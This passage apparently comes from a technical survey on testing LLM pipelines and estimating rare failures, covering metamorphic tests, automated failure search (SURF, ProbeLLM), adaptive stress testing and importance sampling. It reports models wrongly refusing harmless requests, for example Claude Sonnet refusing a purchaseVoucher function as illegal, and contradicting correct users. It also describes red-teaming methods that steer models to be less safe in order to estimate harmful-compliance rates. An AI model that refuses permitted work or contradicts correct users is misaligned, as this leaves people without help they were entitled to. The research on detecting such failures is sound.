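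Hochstein expects a different kind of incident in future, in which agents responsible for fixing an outage make it worse before a person steps in. Boris Tane, whose company sells such agents, argues that they should call a person when they cannot solve a problem. Hochstein worries that an agent may not recognise when it cannot solve one. The forecast is based on accidents with other complex control systems, not on a record of such outages.

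### Failure counts without a denominator

Incident reports seldom include the number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate, and they also miss some of the failures. If people use a component $N$ times, a certain failure occurs with probability $p$, and someone notices and reports it with probability $d$, then

$$\text{expected number of reports} = N \times p \times d$$

Suppose the invoice reader processes 100,000 invoices, returns a wrong total for 1,000 and crashes on 50. If staff report 80% of the crashes but only 1% of the wrong totals, they will file 40 reports of crashes and 10 of wrong totals. Crashes then account for 80% of the reports but less than 5% of the failures. Uneven reporting could also explain part of the large share of crashes among the 705 failures of open models, though nobody knows how much.

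Incident counts depend just as much on how often a system is used. Chen and colleagues found that AI incidents at Microsoft increased nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4, when millions of people were starting to use such models. The services could have become more reliable per request over the same period. The researchers withheld the incident counts, so outsiders could not calculate a rate even if they knew how many requests Microsoft handled.

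Surveys of organisations have a similar weakness. According to a report covered in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI-written code. If each code change has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation reaches an 80% chance of at least one after about 160 changes. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes about 1,600 changes. The survey figure is therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of ten.

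For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that public incident registers also record how widely people use a system, for example in hours of work or tool calls.

The recorded causes are uncertain too, because people assign them afterwards. During an outage, engineers usually want to restore the service first. At Microsoft, code bugs caused 21.5% of severe AI incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They often rolled back to an earlier version or made a temporary fix, which can end an outage without confirming what started it.

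### Where records and experiments agree and differ

Both kinds of evidence show that failures often occur where one part of a pipeline passes data to another. In experiments, models put correct answers under the wrong key or in an invalid format. Format mismatches were the leading cause of faults in agent software. Both also show that replacing a model or the software around it can break a working pipeline, and that wrong results often appear without an error message.

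Typos, extra spaces and rearranged prompts caused substantial performance losses in many experiments, but they hardly appear in the field records. Only 15 of the 705 reports about open models were mainly about a failure to follow instructions, and even those may not have involved a change of wording.

One explanation is that these errors look plausible, so people rarely notice them or trace them to the wording. Another is that they are less common in practice than in experiments, because builders limit what their systems accept and the experiments often used unusually damaged text or small models. The available records cannot show which explanation matters more.

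A company can estimate its own pipeline's failure rate by having people check a random sample of outputs. Unlike a collection of complaints, the sample includes correct outputs and errors that nobody reported. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* do something similar. A model judge rates its confidence in each output, experts review those with low ratings, and the team also checks a random sample of those with high ratings.

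## Automated searches for failures

Checking a random sample of outputs mostly reveals common failures, and only once a component is in use. An automated search can look for rarer failures beforehand by generating thousands of inputs and using the results to choose what to try next. It is hard to judge whether each output is correct, because the new inputs have no reference answers.

### Tests that need no answer key

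One solution is to compare the outputs for two related inputs. This idea is part of CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. As *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023) summarises it, CheckList has three kinds of test. For the invoice reader, they might look like this:

- A minimum functionality test checks a basic ability. A page with one item at €100 and no tax should produce a total of €100. This test does need an answer, but whoever makes the page already knows it.
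- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Adding "Thank you for your business" should leave the date, currency and total the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. If a €50 delivery charge appears on the invoice and the printed total rises to match, the component's total should rise by €50.

Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two inputs. If $f$ is the component, $T$ is a change to the input $x$, and $g$ is the expected change to the output, the rule is

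$$f(T(x)) = g(f(x))$$

For the thank-you message, $g$ leaves the output unchanged, and for the delivery charge, it adds 50 to the total. A tester can apply either rule to thousands of old invoices without knowing the correct total for any of them.

A component can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong on both the original and the changed input. One that always returns the subtotal instead of the total due will pass the thank-you test on every invoice. It would fail the delivery test if the charge appeared below the subtotal, because the charge would raise the total due but not the subtotal. Testing several different relations is therefore safer than testing one relation many times.

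### Changing the words a model relies on

Most random changes to a text don't affect the output, so some testers choose which words to change. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tried this on four small models with up to 500 million parameters. The models sorted film reviews, news stories and software reports into categories.

The most effective way to find influential words was occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls:

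$$\text{influence of a word} = f(\text{text}) - f(\text{text with the word hidden})$$

A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, then rewrote the text. It either toned down the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", or added a misleading one. Two automatic checks removed rewrites that seemed to change the meaning or sounded unnatural.

When the researchers deleted influential words from film reviews, 17.57% of the deletions changed the verdict of one model, DistilBERT, but only 1.71% changed the verdict and also passed these checks. Most of the apparent failures came from damaged or altered reviews.

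Targeting influential words helped only a little. Rewrites that toned down influential words produced valid failures in 4.63% of attempts, compared with 3.91% for random words. Targeting made no significant difference when words were added. Having a model rewrite the sentence helped more than choosing which word to change, since toning words down exposed nearly three times as many valid failures across all tests as deleting them.

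Even these figures may be too high, because the checks were lenient. Another model tested whether a rewrite kept the original meaning by estimating the probability that each text implied the other. A rewrite passed the meaning check if both probabilities were above 0.08. One published example turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It scores well enough to pass both checks, although the review is no longer clearly positive.

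Chen and Besenk, who also had people review the rewrites, report that 94.7% of those that passed the meaning check kept their original category. But their published counts give 73% if the column labels are correct, so the true share is unclear.

### How SURF narrows its search

SURF, the search tool that Murray and colleagues used to find failures in Tülu 3, does not need existing inputs to alter. It builds new prompts from attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". The tester supplies a rubric that describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. The search then works in rounds:

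1. SURF picks up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model being tested answers every prompt.
3. A judge model compares each answer with the rubric and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 should mean a clear failure.
4. SURF adds the results to a buffer and keeps only those with the highest scores.
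5. SURF recalculates the weight of every attribute and uses the weights to pick attributes for the next round.

The weight of attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores $s_j$ of all the prompts in the buffer that used it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind prompt $j$. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts. The first scored 90 and combined "asks a yes-or-no question" with "mentions an invention". The second scored 80 and combined "asks a yes-or-no question" with "is in Dutch". The third scored 30 and had only "mentions an invention". The weights are 170 for yes-or-no questions, 120 for inventions and 80 for Dutch, so in the next round SURF picks these attributes with probabilities of 46%, 32% and 22%.

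The search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. An attribute missing from the buffer has a weight of zero, so SURF can never pick it again under this formula. A promising attribute may therefore disappear early because it happened to be in a poor combination. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel, since each one settles on different combinations.

The starting attributes also limit the search. The researchers took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts, which are mostly requests to a general assistant, so the list might not include an attribute like "the page shows two totals". A company testing an invoice reader would do better to draw attributes from its own documents.

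### What SURF found in models from late 2025

Murray and colleagues searched for five behaviours that are useful in some situations but were wrong in the ones SURF created. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage on which the model broke the rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
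|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |

One refusal would matter to a company that processes invoices. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function, purchaseVoucher, that would work like the existing getInvoiceList. Sonnet refused and warned that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. The researchers attribute the refusal to the financial words in the request. In another case, GPT-5.1 responded to a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather with a Python program.

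To test whether such failures were flukes, the team took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced them only slightly. Most of the failures were repeatable, but an average can hide large differences between wordings. Haiku, for example, always rejected the sums in one form and never in another.

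The low figures for mathematics may mean that the models handle these cases well or that SURF is worse at finding this kind of failure.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its scorecard for wrongful contradiction includes an example in which a user asks when Eli Whitney invented the light bulb. The model correctly replies that Whitney, who is known for the cotton gin, did not invent it, but the scorecard lists this reply as a significant failure on the grounds that the user's claim is at least plausible. A judge that follows this example will count some correct answers as failures.

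Under the scorecard, the judge should also give low scores to prompts about very obscure topics. Even so, it gave a score of 91 to a reply to a question about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law. The reply was strange, because it called the question a fabricated attempt to get around the model's safeguards, but few users would ask that question.

### Tree search and the grouping of errors

A search has to divide its tests between areas where it has already found failures and areas it has barely explored. SURF does this only loosely, through its weights and parallel runs. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which each test can branch into new tests based on it.

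ProbeLLM starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong and builds two trees of questions from them. In the Macro tree, a language model receives a sample of the questions tried so far and writes one on a different topic. In the Micro tree, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a value. The question-writing model can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer. Another model then compares that answer with the tested model's answer.

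To decide which branch $v$ to extend from a point $u$ in the tree, ProbeLLM calculates a score for every branch and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(v) = \hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the number of tests from that branch, $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of them that exposed a failure, and $N(u)$ is the number of tests from all the branches at that point. The square root is a bonus for branches with few tests, and $\beta$ sets its size.

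Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and ProbeLLM has run 100 tests, 90 on foreign currencies and 10 on credit notes. Currencies caused 45 failures and credit notes 2. The scores are 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73 for currencies and 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88 for credit notes, so ProbeLLM tries another credit note, despite the lower failure rate. After 200 tests, with 140 on currencies and 60 on credit notes and the same failure rates, the scores are 0.69 and 0.50, so ProbeLLM returns to currencies.

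The same formula decides whether to use the Macro or the Micro tree. The researchers allowed 100 tests per benchmark for each model.

ProbeLLM then sorts the errors into failure modes. A language model describes what went wrong in each case, and another program converts the question and this description into a list of numbers. A clustering program groups lists that lie close together and leaves out those with no close neighbours. The description matters because two invoices from the same supplier may fail for different reasons, while invoices from different suppliers may fail for the same reason.

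Finally, a language model writes a description of each group. For the larger groups, it receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help keep the description from being too broad. If the invoice reader misreads "480.00−" but handles "−480.00", the failure mode is a minus sign after the amount, not negative amounts in general.

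In 93% of cases, people who checked the groups could pick out an error that did not belong, so the groups mostly made sense. However, 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model, fit no group. Someone would still have to review these one by one, because a serious failure may appear only once in a search.

Newer models made fewer errors, and those errors fell into fewer groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got 75% of the generated questions wrong, with errors in 16 groups. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 29% wrong, with errors in 5 groups, including one on a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

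Errors in the tests matter more for stronger models. Reviewers confirmed the reference answers for 93.6% of the sampled questions, leaving about 6% with wrong or doubtful answers. If the same share applied to each model's tests and every such question counted as a failure, these questions would make up over a fifth of GPT-5.2's recorded errors, compared with less than a tenth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

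*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents. It groups failures by cause and uses the explanations to create new tests that a program can run and check.

### Looking for the most likely failure

SURF and ProbeLLM favour inputs that cause failures, whether or not those inputs are common. Adaptive stress testing, which comes from aviation, looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. A search program controlled a flight simulator and looked for the most probable sequence of events leading to a near collision between two aircraft.

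*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally. Let $s_0, \ldots, s_t$ be the states of the simulated world, $a_0, \ldots, a_t$ the events that the search program chooses, and $E$ the set of states that count as failures:

$$\text{maximise } P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

The program learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for likely events and a penalty if a run ends without a failure. According to *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), the reward can also include a hint about which failure-free runs were more promising.

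Suppose the invoice reader returns a wrong total when an invoice uses a comma as its decimal mark and also shows two totals. If 5% of invoices use the comma, 10% show two totals, and these features are independent, this failure occurs on 0.5% of invoices. Suppose the reader also fails when a stain hides the decimal point, which happens on 0.01% of invoices. Adaptive stress testing would favour the first failure because it is 50 times as likely.

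An aircraft simulation runs over many steps, while the invoice reader receives a whole page at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adapted the method to a program that predicts an aircraft's path and, like the invoice reader, takes all its inputs at once. The search accounted for both how likely the inputs were and how large an error they caused. A company could similarly search for common invoice features that cause large overpayments.

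Lee and Mengshoel also describe a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A company about to replace its model could use it to find likely invoices that the old model reads correctly but the new one misreads.

Engineers have since used adaptive stress testing on self-driving software and electric ferries, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Chakraborty and colleagues used it on language models that plan actions, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, to search for rewordings and sensor faults that change a model's decisions. *ASTPrompter* (2024) looks for likely prompts that lead a model to write unsafe text.

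For language models, the hard part is defining "likely". *ASTPrompter* favors text that a language model considers highly probable. This rules out gibberish but can still allow fluent sentences that no customer would write. A company with an archive of past invoices can instead count how often each feature occurs in them.

### Invalid tests and unreliable judges

A search that rewards failures also rewards cases that only look like failures, such as a question with no answer. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in a search for hallucinations, described in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*. They define hallucinations as answers that misinterpret a supplied text or add claims it does not support.

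The searches began with 500 prompts that asked about a supplied text. One model edited the prompt, another answered it, and a judge model scored the answer and explained the score. The editing model used this explanation to revise the prompt again, and the search kept the highest-scoring version. In the main experiment, which used small models from Mistral and Meta, about three quarters of the searches ended in what the judge rated a strong hallucination.

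An expert then examined 50 of the edited prompts. In 43 of them, the text still contained the answer, but only 35 of those were also free of requests for anything beyond the text. The editing model often shortened the text or removed the instruction to rely on it. One edited prompt included a request to elaborate on Mississippi's secession, although the text contained little about it. A model that draws on general knowledge to answer that prompt is roughly following its instructions.

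Of 219 prompts from the search that passed stricter automatic checks, 89 (41%) still led to answers with unsupported claims. As in Chen and Besenk's study, discarding invalid tests reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them.

The success rate also depended heavily on the judge. For unsupported additions, the search succeeded in 71% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B as judge, 63% with Llama 3.2 3B and 46% with Qwen2.5 7B. The judge both guides the search and marks the result, so a lenient or inaccurate judge can lead the search towards answers that only that judge would score as bad. An expert rescored 41 answers that Llama 3.1 8B had scored at 80 or higher and agreed with it on 35, so most of the high scores reflected real problems.

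These results suggest that testers should check that an input is valid before counting a failure, and score the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the search. Golsefid checked the validity of every generated test. People should also review a sample, since the automatic checks are sometimes wrong.

### Confirming a finding on new inputs

A search that compares many groups of inputs will probably find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose a component fails on 5% of every type of document, and a tester tries 20 documents of each of 20 types. There is about a 79% chance that at least one type will show a failure rate of 15% or more. The tester might then spend a week working on that type, although the component fails on it no more often than on the others.

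Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, propose splitting the tasks in half before the search begins. The tester looks for patterns in one half, writes down the exact claim, and tests it on the other half. They tried this on 80 tasks from τ-bench with an agent based on Qwen3-8B. On the first 40 tasks, adding a planning step and a checking step appeared to raise the success rate by 3.75 percentage points, or three more successful runs out of 80. On the other 40 tasks, the gain was zero. With so few tasks, a small real improvement is still possible, but the first result was not good evidence of one.

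A company can test a suspected failure mode on new inputs. If a search suggests that an invoice reader fails when the minus sign follows the amount, the company can create new invoices written that way and compare the results with those for otherwise identical invoices that have the sign in front.

The findings may also apply to only one model. Lee and colleagues gave 200 prompts developed against Mistral-7B to five models, including Mistral-7B. Each model scored at least 80 for hallucination on 107 to 114 of the prompts, but only 20 prompts caused such a score in all five models. A company that replaces its model can reuse its old list of failures as a quick check, but it needs a new search to find the new model's weaknesses.

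### Why a share of search results is not a failure rate

Suppose the invoice reader fails on 60% of credit notes and 0.5% of other documents, and 1% of the company's documents are credit notes. The failure rate in use is about 1.1%. A search that has learned to concentrate on credit notes might spend 90% of its tests on them, and 54% of its tests would then fail. Both figures are averages of the same failure rates, with different weights:

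$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_k p_k f_k \qquad\qquad \text{share of failed tests} = \sum_k q_k f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the failure rate for documents of type $k$, $p_k$ is that type's share of the documents in use, and $q_k$ is its share of the tests. A good search makes $q_k$ large where $f_k$ is large, so the failure rate in its tests is higher than the rate in use, and the gap grows as the search improves.

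The number of tests in a category also doesn't measure how common a problem is. *CART* (2026), which describes another adaptive search, warns that this number shows only where the search used its budget. Its search ran the most tests on a model's judgement of its own uncertainty and on hallucinations that build on each other, but the category with the highest failure rate, in which a model reveals its identity, received fewer tests.

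The result also depends on which model writes the questions. In ProbeLLM's comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 29%. Its error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. One possible reason for the highest figure is that Llama, an older model, wrote more faulty questions.

SURF's results are even more heavily selected. Fifteen searches of 5 to 15 rounds, with 360 prompts per round, produce between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, but the results table covers only 75. A wrongful-refusal rate of 100% could therefore mean that the model refused fewer than 0.3% of the prompts it received. Low rates are more useful to a builder. Only 1% of the prompts SURF selected for Claude Opus 4.5 led to a wrongful refusal, so this failure was hard to find even with a search aimed at it.

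## Estimating how often rare failures occur

An automated search can show that a component has a fault, but not how often that fault will affect real documents. To estimate a failure rate, a builder needs tests that resemble those documents, or a way to correct for the difference. Very low rates are hard to estimate because nearly every test passes.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the invoice reader gets 300 randomly chosen invoices right. Its failure rate could be zero, but a reader that fails on one invoice in 200 would still have a 22% chance of getting all 300 right. The result is useful for setting an upper limit on the failure rate, above which a perfect result would be very unlikely.

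If the component fails each independent test with probability $p$, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, a pipeline's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean tests to get an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

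*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If the runs were independent, the true misgrading rate could still be about 0.11%.

The 1% bound from 300 tests without a failure holds only if the tests are independent. Testing thirty invoices in ten layouts each doesn't meet this condition, because a component that reads an invoice correctly in one layout will probably do so in others. The tests also have to be new. The invoice reader's builders adjusted its prompt until it handled their sample, so its success on that sample doesn't justify a bound. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

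### Why measuring a rate takes more tests

A bound limits how high the failure rate could be, but a builder comparing two models needs an estimate of the rate itself. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate from $n$ random tests, is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about ten million tests. That many tests would produce around 100 failures, a count that typically varies by about 10.

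| Failure rate | Clean tests needed for this upper bound | Tests needed to measure the rate to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000,000 |

Even the smaller samples may be too large to check. If a clerk needs a minute per invoice, 300,000 invoices take 5,000 hours. A component with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of processing them all without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million or lower.

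### Testing more where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to estimate a rare failure rate by testing more of the inputs that often fail, then correcting for having oversampled them. Suppose 1% of a company's documents are credit notes, and the invoice reader fails on 10% of credit notes but never on ordinary invoices. The reader's overall failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain one failure on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

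The builder could instead test 500 credit notes and 500 ordinary invoices, and would expect about 50 failures. Credit notes make up 50% of these tests but 1% of real documents, so each failure counts as only 0.01 ÷ 0.50 = 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{1000} = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

This matches the true rate. A random sample would need about 53,000 documents to be equally precise.

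In general, let $P(z)$ be the probability of input $z$ in use and $Q(z)$ its probability in the tests. A failure on input $z$ has the weight $w(z) = P(z)/Q(z)$. If $m$ of the $n$ tests fail, on inputs $z_1$ to $z_m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{w(z_1) + w(z_2) + \cdots + w(z_m)}{n}$$

The estimate can become unstable if the tests include too few of some inputs. In the example, a failure on an ordinary invoice would have a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.50 = 1.98. If the reader failed on such invoices, but very rarely, one failure in the sample would nearly triple the estimate. More often, the sample would contain no such failures, and the estimate would be slightly too low.

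### Learning where to test

A builder may not know in advance which inputs fail. Kim and colleagues, who had found that failures cluster on a few values, used the cross-entropy method to find them. Their program chose the values for the blanks in their mathematics templates:

1. It starts by choosing every value of a blank with equal probability, and tests the model on a sample of questions.
2. It keeps only the questions that the model got wrong. If there are none, it leaves the probabilities unchanged and draws another sample.
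3. For each value, it calculates that value's share of the failures, weighting each failure by $P/Q$.
4. It moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares. The small step keeps a few chance failures from having too much influence.
5. After ten rounds, it mixes the original probabilities back in, with a share of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10.
6. It estimates the failure rate from questions drawn with the final probabilities, again weighting each failure by $P/Q$.

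In the invoice example, credit notes start at 1% of the tests and account for all the failures. If every round contains at least one failure, credit notes rise to 10.9% of the tests after one round, 19.8% after two and 65% after ten. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution lowers the ten-round figure to 59%.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the harvest template, where most failures involved the number 35. Most savings were greater than a factor of two but far below 156. There was almost no saving for Gemini on the popcorn template, where its failures were spread out. Majority voting usually increased the savings because the remaining failures were more clustered.

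The published savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the most efficient one, which a builder would not know beforehand. They also simulated repeated runs by drawing from stored answers instead of querying the models again each time.

The estimates were precise enough to show differences between models that an ordinary benchmark would miss. One template is a question about what percentage of a sea animal's length the fish attached to it would cover. With 16 votes per question, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as many. Either model would probably have answered 300 random versions without a mistake.

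### Rare outputs from the same input

Rare failures can occur on ordinary inputs as well as unusual ones, because a model whose word choice is partly random can occasionally give a bad answer to a routine question. This matters more for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times than for an invoice reader at temperature 0, whose errors tend to repeat on the same input.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of these may be errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful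 answer even if none did.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made a less safe version of each model. They calculated the average difference between the original model's hidden states on harmful and harmless examples, and added this difference to the hidden states as the model generated text. They corrected for the change with importance sampling. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

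The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original, because the estimate will usually miss any kind of bad answer that the altered model rarely writes. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this by training the altered model to produce the rare event while limiting how uneven the importance weights are. Their method needs no examples of the event to start. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, defined by the presence of certain tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is counted.

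However, these estimates were rough. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That precision may be enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as still in its early stages, adapts methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues tried its approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, but it did not find any.

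### ALE and fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune, or further train, a model to make a certain failure less common. If this works, the failure may become too rare to measure by counting. ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, estimates the remaining rate by temporarily reversing the effect of the training.

In their main example, a model completes code that compares two secret tokens. The safe version always takes the same time, while an ordinary comparison can reveal information through its timing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the safe version, then applied three steps:

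1. **Amplify.** They adjust the probability of every possible next token according to how much the fine-tuning changed it:

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{original}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{tuned}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 move further away from the fine-tuned model and make the failure more common.

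2. **Locate.** They try several values of $\alpha$ and measure how far the model's outputs move from the original's. No one has to judge these outputs. A program uses the measurements to choose a value at which failures should be common but not yet levelling off, which was 4.5 in this example.

3. **Estimate.** They judge 1,024 outputs at that value, of which 124 (12%) failed. The token probabilities of the failed outputs show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. A straight line with this slope leads back to the rate at −1.

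The distance from 4.5 to −1 is 5.5, so with a slope of 1.5, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model is $0.121 \times e^{-5.5 \times 1.5}$, or about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.6, it would be about 2 in 100,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope, and on the line staying straight over a long distance.

Of 41 estimates made from the line, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. ALE could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 judged outputs, whereas direct counting can require hundreds of thousands.

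The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. This worked well when failures took a single form, but in one longer programming task, none of the failing programs found by direct testing appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate there at about 1% of its true value, while the straight line overestimated it by 31%. The line also had large errors elsewhere, with one estimate five times too high and another about eight times too low.

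ALE requires the token probabilities of both models, which a company that uses a model through an API may not have. The experiments covered only one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Another approach is to test a small sample of prompts and predict the worst result in a much larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, does this by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. Anthropic's article of the same name compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is far down from temperatures measured at several shallow depths.

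The method uses the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. If $p_n$ is the highest probability expected among $n$ prompts, the forecast assumes that $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.07 and then 2.05, so the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

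In one test, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts asking for dangerous information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. Forecasts also depend on which ten prompts happen to score highest. The researchers did not test them on samples more than about a thousand times larger than the original.

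The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The direction of an error matters because underestimating a failure rate can leave a company without a check it needs, while overestimating it may only add unnecessary checks. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that some methods return zero when they fail to find a triggering input, while another tends to overestimate. They argue that the best method depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other. A company that pays invoices automatically is probably safer with an estimate that is somewhat too high.

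### When the mix of inputs changes

Each of these estimates applies to a particular set or mix of inputs. Importance sampling corrects for the mix in the tests, but it still requires the mix in use, $P$. If credit notes grow from 1% to 15% of the company's documents, the reader's failure rate in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. Testing more of the old documents would give a more precise estimate of the old rate but would not reveal this increase.

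The mix can also decide which model is more reliable, as it did with SAP's documents. With 16 votes per question, Kim and colleagues estimated these failure rates on two templates:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Dice questions | 2.55% | 0.34% |
| Popcorn questions | 0.37% | 2.59% |

In an equal mix, both models would fail on about 1.5% of questions, and any other mix would favour one of them.

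Rewording a request can have a much larger effect on rare outputs. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each harmful request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The first figure is uncertain because the probability was too low to check by direct sampling. Even so, an estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting how the model will respond to others.

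The researchers also used some of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for more requests of the same kind, but not whether it can do so for new kinds. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

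### Separate bounds for each type of input

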